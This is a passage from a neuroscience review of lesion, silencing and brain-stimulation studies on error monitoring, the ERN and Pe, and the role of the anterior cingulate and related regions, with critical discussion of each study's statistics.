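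Later papers disagree about what happened in those patients. Maier and colleagues report that they had a larger negative voltage after correct responses, as their own patients did. Ullsperger and von Cramon, in *The Role of Intact Frontostriatal Circuits in Error Processing* (2006), report a smaller one after errors. The distinction matters because a missing error signal and an error signal that follows every response are different faults, though both reduce the difference between error and correct responses that researchers usually report.

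Ullsperger and von Cramon tested seven patients with one-sided lateral prefrontal damage and nine with one-sided damage to the basal ganglia, each group with its own healthy controls. All participants did 480 flanker trials and tried to correct any error they noticed. In both patient groups, the ERN was greatly reduced and the Pe was absent. Brain responses to the arrows were normal, so the damage had not weakened brain potentials in general.

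The basal ganglia patients nonetheless corrected 82% of their errors, against 75% in their control group, and did so at about the same speed (391 and 412 ms). Holroyd and Coles proposed that the basal ganglia compute an error signal and send it to the cingulate. That would explain the loss of the ERN, but the patients evidently had enough information about their errors to correct them. Their speed also complicates the account of the patients with dACC damage. If the process behind the ERN made corrections fast, the basal ganglia patients should have been slow.

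The lateral prefrontal patients corrected 60% of their errors, compared with 89% for their controls. Four of the patients corrected about 90%, while the other three corrected only about 20%. In those three, the damage extended into the white matter and cut fibres that connect the lateral cortex with the dACC and the basal ganglia. Their scalp voltages looked much like those of the four who corrected normally, so the ERN did not indicate which patients could still correct errors.

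An absent ERN also does not prove that the brain produces no error signal. If the wave's timing varies from trial to trial, averaging over many trials spreads it out until it is barely visible. The basal ganglia patients' response times did vary more than their controls', which fits this explanation. Ullsperger and von Cramon also point out that every lesion was at least a year and a half old, so other regions or new strategies may have taken over.

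Damage to the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain between the basal ganglia and the cortex, can have similar effects. In *Altered Error Processing following Vascular Thalamic Damage*, patients with thalamic strokes had a smaller ERN and noticed fewer of their errors. They also made more errors, so their monitoring may have suffered because the task was harder for them.

Brain damage alone isn't enough to produce these changes. *Preserved performance monitoring and error detection in left hemisphere stroke* describes 24 patients with normal ERN, Pe and error detection, although many had problems with language or skilled movement. The ERN seems to depend on a network that links the medial and lateral frontal cortex with the basal ganglia and thalamus. When the ERN is weak, some part of that network is probably damaged, but the ERN alone doesn't show which part.

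### Surgical lesions tested before and after

Comparisons between patients and healthy people assume that the patients would have performed normally before the damage. Surgery sometimes lets researchers check this. In a cingulotomy, surgeons destroy a few cubic centimetres of the dACC to treat severe obsessive-compulsive disorder that has not responded to other treatment. The patient is awake for part of the operation and can do a task immediately before and after the lesion.

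In *Human Dorsal Anterior Cingulate Cortex Neurons Mediate Ongoing Behavioral Adaptation* (2012), Sheth, Mian and colleagues tested six patients during surgery. Three numbers appeared on a screen, and the patient pressed a button for the one that differed from the other two. For "323", the answer is 2. On harder trials, the position of the differing number, the identity of the other two, or both suggested a wrong button. Four of the patients repeated the task straight after the lesion.

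The lesion barely changed overall performance. Patients made errors on 1.4% of trials before it and 1.3% after it, their average speed was the same, and harder trials still took longer. But the lesion eliminated the previous trial's effect on response speed. Before it, patients responded faster after a trial of similar difficulty and slower after a trial of different difficulty.

This experiment provides better evidence about location than a stroke can, and the brain had almost no time to reorganise. But no comparison group without a lesion repeated the task, so fatigue or the surgery may have contributed. The patients' disorder might also matter, since Modirrousta, Meek and colleagues found impaired trial-by-trial adjustment in people with obsessive-compulsive disorder who had not had the operation. The main limitation is that the patients made too few errors to study how they detected them.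 The experiment shows that the dACC helps people adjust to the difficulty of recent trials, which is related to adjusting after a mistake but not the same.

Williams, Bush and colleagues (2004), in *Human anterior cingulate neurons and the integration of monetary reward*, had earlier studied cingulotomy patients who chose movements according to changing rewards. After surgery, the patients made more errors when a reduced reward signaled which movement to make. Because this cue was external, they did not have to detect their own mistakes.

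### The case that the dACC is not necessary

Many theories of the dACC hold that it detects conflict between possible responses, not only errors, and signals other regions to increase control. If so, people without a working dACC should do badly on tasks with a lot of conflict.

Fellows and Farah tested four patients with dACC damage in *Is anterior cingulate cortex necessary for cognitive control?* (2005). The patients were slower than healthy people on the Stroop task overall, but conflict between word and colour did not slow them more than it slowed healthy people. They also adjusted normally when the share of conflict trials changed. Three of the patients later took part in Modirrousta and Fellows's experiments, in which every patient was slow to correct errors. The same people can therefore cope well with conflict and still have trouble with a part of error monitoring.

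Boschin, Brkic and colleagues (2016), in *Distinct Roles for the Anterior Cingulate and Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortices During Conflict*, criticised that test for putting the block with mostly conflict trials first, because this may have made naming the colour so automatic that the words interfered less later. In their own task, which avoided such habits, participants matched coloured shapes by either colour or shape, and the rule changed without warning. On low-conflict trials one option matched the sample in both colour and shape, while on high-conflict trials one option matched its colour and another its shape.

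Three patients with cingulate damage handled conflict about as well as their matched controls. They also showed no significant loss of the usual adaptation, in which people respond faster to a conflict trial when it follows another conflict trial. Three patients with dorsolateral prefrontal damage did lose this adaptation. Boschin and colleagues concluded that the adaptation requires the dorsolateral region but not the cingulate, which agrees with earlier lesion studies in monkeys on the same task.

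The statistics are weaker than this contrast suggests. The test for a loss of adaptation gave a z-score of 1.81 in the dorsolateral group and 1.29 in the cingulate group. Neither reaches 1.96, the usual threshold for a two-tailed test. The dorsolateral result counts as significant because the researchers had predicted its direction and used a one-tailed test. The difference between the two scores is small, so six patients can't establish that the regions have different roles.

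Another problem is location, because the three cingulate lesions did not overlap and one was in the lowest part of the region, far from the dACC. Some researchers argue that humans detect conflict between abstract decisions in area 32′, a strip along the upper edge of the dACC that these lesions hardly touched. Boschin and colleagues reply that Fellows and Farah's patients still coped with conflict, even though their lesions were larger and included this strip. They think the task matters more than the location of the lesion. Their two rules were equally familiar and equally rewarded, and the cingulate may be important only when the right response has to overcome a habit.

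### Lesion mapping in larger groups

With larger groups of patients, researchers can search for the critical region rather than choose it in advance. In lesion-symptom mapping, they trace each patient's damage onto a standard brain divided into small cubes called voxels. At each voxel, they compare the scores of patients with and without damage there. If the patients with damage do clearly worse, the tissue at that voxel may be necessary for the task.

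With thousands of voxels, some will show a difference by chance, so the significance threshold has to be strict, and real but modest effects can fall below it. Stroke damage also follows the arteries, so if strokes that destroy region A usually destroy its neighbour B as well, both will appear on the map even when only A matters.

Cipolotti, Mole and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitive control & the anterior cingulate cortex*, studied 176 patients with strokes or tumours, 102 of them with frontal damage. The patients had two minutes to name the ink colours of 112 colour words, and those with left frontal damage did worst. The team mapped the effect of damage on the score using a statistical model that separates this effect from patterns in which areas tend to be damaged together. Performance depended on the left lateral frontal cortex and nearby temporal areas, but not on the cingulate.

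A blank area on such a map may only mean that too few patients had damage there. The researchers therefore mapped a second task, in which the same patients produced as many words beginning with S as they could. That map did include part of the cingulate, so enough patients had damage there to reveal at least one effect. The researchers also compared how well damage to different regions accounted for the Stroop scores, using an index on which lower is better. The lateral regions alone scored 6.4, the cingulate alone 12.2, and the two together 13.3, so adding information about cingulate damage did not improve on the lateral regions alone.

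This is the best evidence against the claim that people need the dACC for the Stroop task, but it is less decisive about control in general. Every word on the sheet conflicted with its ink colour, so naming colours may have become automatic, an objection Boschin and colleagues raise against earlier Stroop studies. All the lesions were on one side, so the intact side may have been enough to do the task.

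Cipolotti and colleagues measured performance with a total score. They argue that damage to the cingulate would lower this score if the region either exerted control or adjusted it. But the surgical patients studied by Sheth and colleagues lost their trial-by-trial adjustment with no change in average speed or accuracy. Every item on the test sheet also involves conflict, so there is little variation to adjust to.

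Cipolotti and colleagues also make an argument that does not depend on lesions. Whether two actions conflict depends on the person's goal and on what each action would bring about. A detector would need this information before it could signal conflict, but working it out is the problem the signal is meant to help the controller solve. They also argue that the brain can learn which choices were wrong only from their final results, so an internal stage has no independent standard of correctness. They cite large language models as an example of complex behaviour without a controller, because the design of these models includes neither a separate control mechanism nor a detector to trigger one.

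The simulation by Yeung and colleagues is a partial reply, because its detector caught most errors from response conflict alone. A system can therefore contain information about an error before any result arrives. The simulation does not explain how a brain would learn to use that information, although people get outside feedback often enough that they could learn what response conflict usually means. The example of language models is also limited, because a network designed without a dedicated checker could still develop internal signals about its own errors during training.

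These studies make it hard to argue that the dACC is necessary for coping with conflict. They do not establish whether it is necessary for error monitoring, because Boschin and colleagues analysed only correct responses and Cipolotti and colleagues counted correctly named colours. The patient evidence on errors supports a limited role for the dACC in correcting them quickly. Damage to the dACC has not been shown to stop people from noticing their mistakes, but the patient groups were so small that the studies could have missed a considerable loss of this ability.

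### A feedback signal that depends on the right dACC

The clearest link between dACC damage and a brain signal comes from an experiment on external feedback. In *Lesions of anterior cingulate cortex disrupt an electrophysiological signature of goal completion*, Oerlemans, Alejandro and colleagues (2026) studied the reward positivity, the difference between the brain's responses to good and bad feedback. This difference is largest over the front midline of the scalp about 300 ms after the feedback arrives. Clay Holroyd, the senior researcher, had predicted more than twenty years earlier that the reward positivity comes from the dACC.

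The team tested 68 stroke patients with frontal damage. In each of 200 trials, the patient turned left or right in a simulated maze and then saw an apple or an orange, one of which meant the choice was correct. The computer actually picked the fruit at random. In the six patients with damage in the right dACC, the average reward positivity peaked at 0.05 microvolts, compared with 0.81 microvolts in the other 62.

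The statistical support is more modest than these figures suggest. In the map of the whole lesioned area, the highest score was in the right dACC (z = 2.4), but it was not significant after correction for the number of voxels. The researchers had also planned a narrower test of five small regions in and around the dACC, chosen from their earlier recordings inside the brain. Two regions on the right were significant, with scores of 1.96 and 1.85. That test was one-tailed, so it could detect only smaller signals after damage, and a two-tailed test would have required stronger evidence.

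The result is more credible because the regions were chosen in advance rather than found by a search. But the earlier recordings had pointed to the left side. Oerlemans and colleagues think they had too few patients to find an effect there, since at most three had damage at the same spot on the left and the analysis required four. An average over six people is also easily distorted, especially if their responses peak at different times. The voltages after the reward positivity were smaller in these patients too, so the damage may have affected feedback processing more widely.

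The reward positivity is distinct from the ERN because it follows external feedback. The result fits Vidal and colleagues' suggestion that the cingulate reacts to negative feedback while the SMA and pre-SMA evaluate each response. It does not test the claim about the SMA and pre-SMA, because the feedback was random, so no turn in the maze was right or wrong and the patients had no errors of their own to detect.

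## Silencing experiments in animals

In animals, unlike in stroke patients, researchers can choose which tissue to damage or silence and can test the same animal with and without that tissue.

A surgical lesion is permanent, but three other methods are reversible. Muscimol, a drug that activates inhibitory receptors, silences the tissue around an injection for hours. In chemogenetics, researchers use a virus to give chosen neurons an artificial receptor, and a drug that acts on this receptor then quiets them. In optogenetics, the virus delivers a light-sensitive protein instead, so light from an implant can silence the neurons for a few seconds at a time, which is short enough to fit between one trial and the next.

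Animals have to learn a task through rewards, which makes error monitoring harder to study. In most silencing experiments, the animal learns that it was wrong from a missing reward or a time-out, so it doesn't need to detect the error itself. Experiments that withhold feedback until the animal has judged its own answer come closer to testing error monitoring.

### Cingulate lesions and the use of past rewards

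Early work in monkeys linked the cingulate to missing rewards. Shima and Tanji (1998), in *Role for cingulate motor area cells in voluntary movement selection*, recorded from the rostral cingulate motor area while monkeys chose movements according to the reward they expected, and also inactivated the area chemically. They suggested that its cells help to process the reward information used to choose a movement. According to the review *Medial frontal cortex*, cells in the cingulate groove fire when an action doesn't bring the expected reward and the animal has to try another, but they fire less, or not at all, when an external cue signals the switch.

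*Optimal decision making and the anterior cingulate cortex* (Kennerley, Walton and colleagues, 2006) tested whether monkeys need the region to react to an error. In one task, the monkeys used rewards to work out which response to make. Cingulate lesions did not impair performance on the trial straight after a mistake, where the monkeys should have done worst if the region detects errors or triggers their correction. Instead, the lesioned monkeys failed to keep making a response that was bringing rewards. In a second task, they had trouble combining the risk of an option with its payoff.

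Kennerley and colleagues concluded that the region's essential role is to guide choices by the history of actions and outcomes. A monkey that reacts only to its latest result can still switch after a failure, but it can't use a run of past successes to stick with a good choice. This supports the prediction by Fu and colleagues that dACC damage would impair learning from errors. It is weaker evidence for their prediction that error detection would survive, because the monkeys could tell from the rewards when they had gone wrong. A lesion could have abolished their internal error signal without changing their scores.

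Mansouri and colleagues used lesions to study conflict in monkeys doing the colour-or-shape matching task that Boschin and colleagues later adapted for patients. According to *Prefrontal Contribution to Decision-Making under Free-Choice Conditions*, dorsolateral prefrontal lesions impaired the monkeys' ability to adapt after a conflict trial, but cingulate lesions did not.

The effect of the dorsolateral lesions is compatible with the conflict theory, which assigns control to the lateral cortex. The normal adaptation after cingulate lesions counts against the theory, because it says that those lesions would have left the lateral cortex with no conflict signal to act on. *Working Memory in the Service of Executive Control Functions* suggests why the lateral cortex might manage without the cingulate cortex. To adapt, an animal has to remember the conflict until the next trial, and neurons in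 the dorsolateral cortex already register how much conflict there is.

### Post-error slowing without the medial frontal cortex

In *Common medial frontal mechanisms of adaptive control in humans and rodents* (2013), Nandakumar Narayanan and colleagues trained rats to hold down a lever for one second and then let go. When a rat made an error by letting go too early, it normally took longer to let go on the next trial. This slowing disappeared when the researchers injected muscimol into the medial frontal cortex of six rats.

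The rats also let go too early more often and responded faster overall, so they may simply have become hasty. Their errors came in runs, which made it misleading to compare all trials after errors with all trials after correct responses. The researchers therefore compared matched sequences of three trials, either three correct responses or an early release followed by two correct responses. Without muscimol, the rats slowed down after the early release and sped up again after the next correct response, but with muscimol they did neither.

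If muscimol had made the rats faster in general, they should have responded faster after both errors and correct responses. In the matched sequences, muscimol significantly speeded up responses after errors (p < 0.04) but not after correct responses (p = 0.42). This favours a specific loss of adjustment after errors. But one significant and one nonsignificant result do not establish that the two effects differ, especially with six rats.

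In recordings from the rats' motor cortex, slow oscillations were normally stronger after errors, and muscimol in the medial frontal cortex removed this difference. But the firing of motor cortex neurons still reflected the previous trial's outcome as well as before. These neurons therefore still carried information about the error, even though the rats no longer slowed down in response to it.

Silencing a whole region often affects many abilities at once. In *Optogenetic Inhibition of Rat Anterior Cingulate Cortex Impairs the Ability to Initiate*, rats had trouble starting trials, staying on task and completing sessions, and their accuracy fell too. These problems would make any change in how the rats respond to errors hard to interpret.

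One remedy is to target only the neurons that project to a particular brain region. *Prefrontal Cortical to Mediodorsal Thalamus Projection Neurons Regulate Posterror Adaptive Control* did this chemogenetically in rats and found that medial prefrontal neurons projecting to the mediodorsal thalamus regulate how quickly the animals respond after errors.

Researchers can also score ordinary performance and adjustment separately. In *Prediction-error signals in anterior cingulate cortex drive task-switching*, four mice alternated between blocks where they had to respond to a visual pattern and blocks where they had to ignore it. The researchers silenced the cingulate and calculated d′ from stable stretches of each block, then separately counted how many trials a mouse needed to adapt after the rule changed. A mouse that saw the patterns poorly would have a low d′ even in the stable stretches,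 but a mouse that only failed to notice the rule change would not.

### Silencing one pathway for three seconds

The most precise of these interventions targeted a specific pathway at a specific time. In *Post-error Recruitment of Frontal-Sensory Cortical Projections Promotes Attention in Mice*, Norman, Riceberg and colleagues (2021) studied neurons that run from the anterior cingulate to the visual cortex. A white square appeared briefly in one of five windows on a touchscreen, and the mouse had to touch that window to get milk. A wrong touch or a missed square led to a five-second time-out.

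The researchers first recorded from these neurons. The neurons were more active before and during the square if the mouse had made an error on the previous trial, but their activity did not differ between trials the mouse went on to get right and trials it got wrong. So the activity reflected the past error more than the coming response.

The researchers then put a light-sensitive protein into cingulate neurons and shone light on the visual cortex, where those neurons' fibres end. This silenced their connection to the visual cortex and left their other connections largely unaffected. The light came on in half of the trials, so each of the eight mice served as its own control.

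| Time of silencing | Correct responses after an error | Correct responses after a correct trial |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 2 seconds before the square | No significant change | No significant change |
| Last 3 seconds before the square | Fewer | No significant change |
| First second of the square | No significant change (p = 0.055) | No significant change |

Silencing the pathway hurt performance only after errors, which suggests that the mice did not need it simply to see the square. A general loss of motivation would have hurt performance after correct trials too, and it would have made the mice slower to collect their milk, which they were not. Light had no effect in mice whose neurons carried a fluorescent marker in place of the light-sensitive protein. Stimulating the pathway before the square appeared, with 30 pulses of light per second, improved performance, again only after errors.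 Five pulses per second had no significant effect.

The evidence for the timing is weaker than the evidence for the effect of a previous error. The effect of silencing during the square was close to significant after errors, and the researchers tested each period on a different day. The early and late periods also overlap by a second. If the effect is as precise as it appears in the table, the critical time is probably the last two seconds before the square.

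Another explanation is that mice need this pathway whenever their attention is poor. They generally did worse after an error than after a correct trial, so many errors may have occurred during periods of inattention. Norman, Bateh and colleagues (2022) made this more plausible in a follow-up, *Frontal-Sensory Cortical Projections Become Dispensable for Attentional Performance*, where they found that mice could do without the pathway when the task was less demanding.

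The pathway may not work by improving vision. Broom, Imbriotis and colleagues (2022), in *Recruitment of frontal sensory circuits during visual discrimination*, imaged fibres from a similar part of the frontal cortex while mice did a different visual task. The fibres' activity correlated with licking and varied with reward, but was not linked to better coding of what the mice saw. This doesn't undo the silencing result, but it weakens the claim that errors recruit the pathway to sharpen attention.

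Researchers have since used timed silencing to study questions other than errors. González, Malvaez and colleagues (2025), in *A Common Stay-on-Goal Mechanism in the Anterior Cingulate Cortex*, silenced the rat cingulate during particular phases of choices about information and effort. They propose that the region keeps the animal on its goal, which would also fit the behavior of the monkeys that could not stick with a rewarded response.

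### Rats that choose well but wait badly

Lak, Costa and colleagues (2014), in *Orbitofrontal Cortex Is Required for Optimal Waiting Based on Decision Confidence*, measured how rats judged their own answers, which none of the experiments so far required. A rat sniffed a mixture of two odours and went left or right depending on which was stronger. A correct choice brought water after an unpredictable delay of up to eight seconds, but an error brought neither water nor a signal, so the rat had to decide when to give up and start a new trial. The researchers also withheld the water on 10–15% of correct trials to see how long rats would wait when they were right.

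A rat that is confident should wait longer. Lak and colleagues derived the best waiting time:

waiting time = τ × ln[ C/(1 − C) × (1 − κτ)/(κτ) ]

C is the rat's confidence that it chose correctly, and κ is the number of rewards per second it could expect by moving on. The constant τ, here 1.5 seconds, describes how quickly long delays become rare. Suppose κτ is 0.1, which means about one reward every 15 seconds. A rat with a confidence of 0.9 should wait about 6.6 seconds, and one with a confidence of 0.6 about 3.9 seconds. The real rats followed this pattern, with choices at chance level on the trials where they gave up soonest and nearly perfect on those where they waited longest.

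The team then injected muscimol into the orbitofrontal cortex of four rats. The rats chose as accurately as before, and their average waiting time did not change significantly. But they gave up sooner after correct choices and waited longer after errors, so their waiting time predicted less reliably whether they were right. The table compares this result with what different impairments should produce.

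| Possible impairment | Accuracy of choices | Waiting after correct choices | Waiting after errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patience or motivation | Unchanged | Shorter | Shorter |
| Sense of smell | Lower | Shorter | Longer |
| Use of confidence | Unchanged | Shorter | Longer |
| Observed result | Unchanged | Shorter | Longer |

If a rat's sense of smell gets worse and the rat allows for this, the same model predicts that the noisier evidence will bring its confidence after right and wrong choices closer together. Its waiting times would then look the same as if its self-judgement had failed. The claim therefore depends on the accuracy of the choices, and a clear drop in accuracy would have refuted it.

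Five more rats, whose injection tubes had missed the target, show that the experiment could have detected such a drop. In two, the tubes also reached the piriform cortex, which processes smell, and muscimol made their choices less accurate. In the other three, the tubes lay too far to the side, and muscimol affected neither choices nor waiting.

The orbitofrontal cortex's contribution remains unclear. Lak and colleagues think other areas probably compute confidence along with the choice and pass it to the orbitofrontal cortex, which may also have a broader role in timing. In *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to context-dependent timing under ambiguity*, a 2026 study of eight mice, muscimol in this region stopped the animals from adapting the timing of their responses to the context. A rat with this problem might know how confident it was and still fail to adjust its wait to match.

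The experiment also doesn't show that rats notice their errors. In the model, confidence depends on how far the smell seemed from an even mixture, so it is first-order and never falls below 0.5 at the moment of choice. A rat may give up early because the smell was ambiguous, without registering that it chose the wrong side.

### Monkeys that remember well but bet badly

In *Causal neural network of metamemory for retrospection in primates* (2017), Miyamoto, Osada and colleagues separated monkeys' judgement of their own memory from their memory performance. Two macaques saw four pictures in a row and, after a few seconds, a test picture. They moved a joystick towards the picture if it had been in the list and towards a "not seen" symbol if it had not. They then chose a high or a low bet, with no feedback on whether they had been right.

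After a high bet, one monkey received 0.8 millilitres of reward if its answer was correct, and no reward and a ten-second time-out if it was wrong. After a low bet, it received 0.6 millilitres if correct and 0.5 if wrong. Even without the time-out, this monkey should have bet low whenever its chance of being right was below about 71%. A low bet therefore indicates doubt, but not necessarily that the monkey had recognised an error.

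The researchers scored the bets with the phi coefficient, the correlation between being right and betting high. A monkey scores about 0.29 if it bets high on 30 of 45 correct answers and on 5 of 15 wrong ones, and zero if its bets are unrelated to its accuracy.

Brain scans during the task identified two targets in the frontal cortex, one in area 9, on the upper side of the prefrontal cortex, and one in the front part of the supplementary eye field, a region where monkeys also have error neurons. Muscimol impaired bets about only the first three pictures in the list when injected into area 9, and about only the last picture when injected into the supplementary eye field. Neither injection significantly changed recognition, measured by d′, and saline injections had no effect on betting.

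This double dissociation rules out more explanations than a single spared ability could. If muscimol had made the monkeys forget what the bets meant or lose interest in the larger reward, their bets about every picture should have worsened. If it had weakened their memory, d′ should have fallen. The researchers also found the same dissociation using meta-d′ minus d′, which accounts for task performance (p = 0.039).

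This finding rests on little data. A session typically had 60 trials before the injection and 60 after it, and the test picture came from the list on only half of them. If each position came up equally often, only seven or eight trials in each set tested the last picture. Each area was tested in nine sessions, and the loss for the last picture was just significant (p = 0.046). The statistics also treat sessions as the unit of analysis, so they provide little evidence about how much other monkeys might differ from these two.

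Miyamoto, Setsuie and colleagues (2018), in *Reversible Silencing of the Frontopolar Cortex Selectively Impairs Metacognitive Judgment on Non-experience*, later silenced a third area, area 10 at the front of the brain, and impaired the monkeys' confidence judgements about pictures they had not seen. Juntendo University (2018) reports that, in brain scans, activity in area 10 predicted how well the monkeys judged their answers about unseen pictures, while activity in area 9 did so for pictures they had seen. Self-judgement in this task thus seems to draw on different areas for different kinds of memory. A researcher who silenced area 10 and tested only familiar pictures might wrongly conclude that it had no role in self-judgement.

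Kwok, Cai and Buckley (2019), in *Mnemonic Introspection in Macaques Is Dependent on Superior Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortex*, used permanent lesions and found that monkeys' judgements of their own memory depend on the upper dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and not on the orbitofrontal cortex, the region that mattered in rats. The studies used different species, and the rats were judging a smell rather than a memory. Monkeys also have time to recover after a permanent lesion, which rats do not have in the hours after an injection. But if the orbitofrontal cortex were a general centre for confidence, its loss should have affected judgements about memory too.

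## Magnetic and weak electrical stimulation of healthy people

Researchers can disturb a healthy volunteer's cortex through the skull with magnetic pulses or weak electric currents, but they can't inject a drug into the brain to silence it. Stimulation changes brain activity much less than a lesion or muscimol does, and it is less precise. Its advantage is that the same person can do a task with and without stimulation, report mistakes, and wear electrodes that record the ERN and Pe.

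### How the methods act and how deep they reach

In transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS), a coil held against the head produces a brief magnetic pulse that drives an electric current through the tissue beneath. A single pulse first excites the neurons under the coil and then leaves them less active for a while, as Huvermann, Berlijn and colleagues (2025) explain in *Cerebellar Single-Pulse TMS Differentially Affects Early and Late Error Processing*. Researchers can time the pulse to a particular moment in a trial. In repetitive TMS, they give a long train of pulses. A train of about one pulse per second leaves the cortex less excitable for several minutes afterwards, so people can do the task during that time without the coil clicking.

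Direct-current stimulation passes one or two milliamps between two electrodes on the head for about 20 minutes. The current is too weak to make neurons fire, but it shifts their resting voltage. Neurons usually become easier to excite under the positive electrode (the anode) and harder to excite under the negative one (the cathode). Alternating-current stimulation reverses the current's direction several times a second, which may synchronize the brain's own rhythms with the current.

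All these methods act mainly near the surface. The magnetic field weakens quickly with distance, so a standard figure-of-eight coil stimulates mostly the outer two or three centimetres beneath the scalp. That is deep enough to reach the pre-SMA, but the dACC lies deeper. A larger "double cone" coil reaches further down but also stimulates the tissue above its target. Electric currents spread widely through the head.

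Stimulation at the brain's surface can still influence the dACC through connecting fibres. Huvermann and colleagues cite a brain-imaging experiment in which pulses at the crown of the head lowered activity in the anterior cingulate. A change after stimulation over the front midline therefore doesn't show whether the pre-SMA, the dACC or a connection between them is responsible. Low-intensity focused ultrasound could help to separate these possibilities, because it can concentrate sound waves on a small spot as deep as the dACC.

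### Pulses that cause errors

Stimulation can change how many mistakes people make as well as how they respond to them. In *Subsecond changes in top down control exerted by human medial frontal cortex*, Taylor, Nobre and Rushworth (2007) gave people a flanker task and stimulated the left dorsal medial frontal cortex on half of the trials. The pulses began 100 ms before the arrows appeared and ended 100 ms after. Participants made more errors, but only with the right hand, which the left side of the brain controls, and only when the flankers conflicted with the middle arrow. Pulses at a control site had no such effect.

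Taylor and colleagues also recorded the lateralized readiness potential, a voltage that shows which hand the motor cortex is preparing to move. On conflict trials, people normally start to prepare the wrong hand before they switch to the correct one. The pulses increased this preparation of the wrong hand, starting 180 ms after the arrows appeared. They concluded that the region helps resolve conflict between responses, not just detect it.

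Patients with dACC damage cope with conflict about as well as healthy people, which seems to contradict this result. The two findings may both hold, because TMS mainly affects tissue near the brain's surface. The pulses probably acted on the pre-SMA or its neighbours, while the patients' damage centred on the cingulate.

We can learn little about error monitoring from the experiment because the pulses ended before most people would have responded. But it makes other studies that stimulated the same region harder to interpret. If stimulation makes errors more frequent, people may come to expect them, and the ERN is usually smaller for expected errors. A smaller ERN could then result from worse performance rather than weaker monitoring.

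### A smaller ERN with a larger Pe

Rollnik, Schröder and colleagues (2004), in *Functional lesions and human action monitoring*, used slow repetitive TMS on 11 young adults. Participants received 60 seconds of stimulation at 0.9 pulses per second (about 54 pulses) before each three-minute stretch of a flanker task. They had to correct any error immediately.

After stimulation over the medial frontal cortex, the ERN was smaller than without stimulation, but the Pe was larger. Participants also corrected slightly fewer errors. In another session, stimulation over the lateral frontal cortex changed neither the ERN nor the Pe.

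Huvermann and colleagues found a similar pattern when they stimulated the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps predict the results of movements. If the frontal cortex uses these predictions to judge a response, disturbing the cerebellum should weaken the ERN.

The 24 participants learned by trial and error which of two keys to press for each of several Chinese characters. For half of the characters, the correct key won money 80% of the time and the wrong one 20% of the time. Feedback for the other half was random, and those characters were left out of the analysis. A single pulse came either 100 ms after the character appeared or 100 ms before the feedback. In one session the coil was over the left cerebellum, and in the other over the crown of the head (the vertex), a common control site.

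At the start of the task, participants did not yet know the right answers, and the ERN was similar after right and wrong responses. Late in the task, with pulses over the vertex, the voltage was 1.9 microvolts more negative after errors than after correct responses. With pulses over the cerebellum, the difference was 0.75 microvolts and no longer significant.

The Pe changed in the opposite direction. When the pulse came soon after the character, the Pe was 2.3 microvolts larger for errors than for correct responses with cerebellar stimulation, and 0.7 microvolts larger with vertex stimulation. Pulses just before the feedback did not produce this increase. Those pulses always came after the ERN and Pe of the same trial, so they could affect the two signals only in later trials, by changing what people learned.

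Participants learned equally well in both sessions, though with cerebellar stimulation they switched less readily between the two keys. Nobody asked them to report errors, so the experiment doesn't show that a larger Pe made them more aware of their mistakes.

### A smaller Pe with a normal ERN

Slow TMS over the lateral frontal cortex can reduce the Pe alone. *Repetitive TMS over the left dorsolateral prefrontal cortex modulates the error positivity* (Masina, Tarantino and colleagues, 2019) tested 15 people on three days. Each day, participants received 1,200 pulses in 20 minutes over the left or right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex or the vertex.

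Participants then saw a stream of colour words and pressed a key for each word whose meaning matched its ink colour, unless it repeated the previous word. If they pressed when they should have held back, they had to press the space bar to report the error.

| Measure | Left lateral site | Right lateral site | Vertex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported errors on mismatched colours | 99% | 98% | 97% |
| Reported errors on repeated words | 69% | 71% | 72% |
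| Pe after errors | Smaller | Normal | Normal |
| ERN after errors | Normal | Normal | Normal |

The Pe analysis included only errors that participants had reported, so a larger share of unnoticed errors can't explain the smaller Pe. Masina and colleagues suggest, in line with Steinhauser and Yeung's account of the Pe, that the stimulation weakened the evidence for an error but left it above the level at which people conclude that they were wrong.

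The result is tentative because the left site and the vertex differed only when the voltage after errors was considered by itself. When the researchers subtracted the voltage after correct responses, they reported that the difference between the two voltages was smaller for the left site than for the right, but they did not report that it was smaller than for the vertex. They also advised caution because the two voltages had different timing. Each person contributed only about 25 errors per session.

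### What the opposite patterns suggest about two stages

The ERN and the Pe probably depend on partly separate processes. If error monitoring were a single chain, in which the process behind the ERN passed its result to the process behind the Pe, a weaker ERN should bring a weaker Pe. Rollnik and colleagues and Huvermann and colleagues instead found that the two signals changed in opposite directions, and in the lateral frontal experiment the Pe shrank while the ERN stayed normal. Partly separate processes would also fit the patients with cingulate damage who had a weak ERN but reported their errors accurately.

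Huvermann and colleagues checked whether the larger Pe was a consequence of the smaller ERN. Across trials, the two voltages were almost uncorrelated (−0.04). Stimulation also still affected the Pe after they controlled for the size of the ERN, although the ERN explained a little of the variation in the Pe.

The Pe may be larger because the later process takes over some of the function of the earlier one, or because stimulation makes errors stand out more than they should. Stimulation could also make the whole voltage more positive from the response onwards. This would make a negative wave look smaller and the positive wave after it look larger, even if neither stage of monitoring had changed.

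Such a general shift can't explain the cerebellar results, because Huvermann and colleagues compared errors with correct responses, and a shift that affected both equally would cancel out. The shift remains a serious concern for the largest study of direct-current stimulation.

### Direct current over the front midline

The best-known result comes from Reinhart and Woodman (2014), *Causal Control of Medial–Frontal Cortex Governs Electrophysiological and Behavioral Indices of Performance Monitoring and Learning*. They applied current over the medial frontal cortex for 20 minutes, then had people do a task that combined learning with stop signals. When the cathode was over the front midline, the ERN shrank and people made more errors and slowed down less after them, whereas the ERN grew when the anode was there. The benefits of stimulation lasted nearly five hours, and the brain potentials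 linked to perception and response preparation did not change.

Since these potentials didn't change, the current probably didn't alter brain activity in general. But because the error rate changed along with the ERN, the results don't show which change caused the other.

Balzus, Klawohn and colleagues (2022) used almost the same stimulation in *Non-invasive brain stimulation modulates neural correlates of performance monitoring*. They tested 28 patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder, who often have a large ERN, and 28 healthy people of similar age, gender and education. They preregistered their hypotheses and analysis plan. Each participant had one session of cathodal current and one of sham stimulation, at least five days apart, and neither the participant nor the experimenter knew which was which. A flanker task of 480 trials followed.

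| Measure | Effect of cathodal current compared with sham | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Voltage just after errors (ERN) | 0.86 microvolts less negative | 0.052 |
| Voltage just after correct responses | 0.65 microvolts less negative | 0.034 |
| Pe after errors | 0.94 microvolts more positive | 0.013 |
| Slowing after an error | 1 ms more | 0.83 |
| Accuracy | No significant change | 0.57 |

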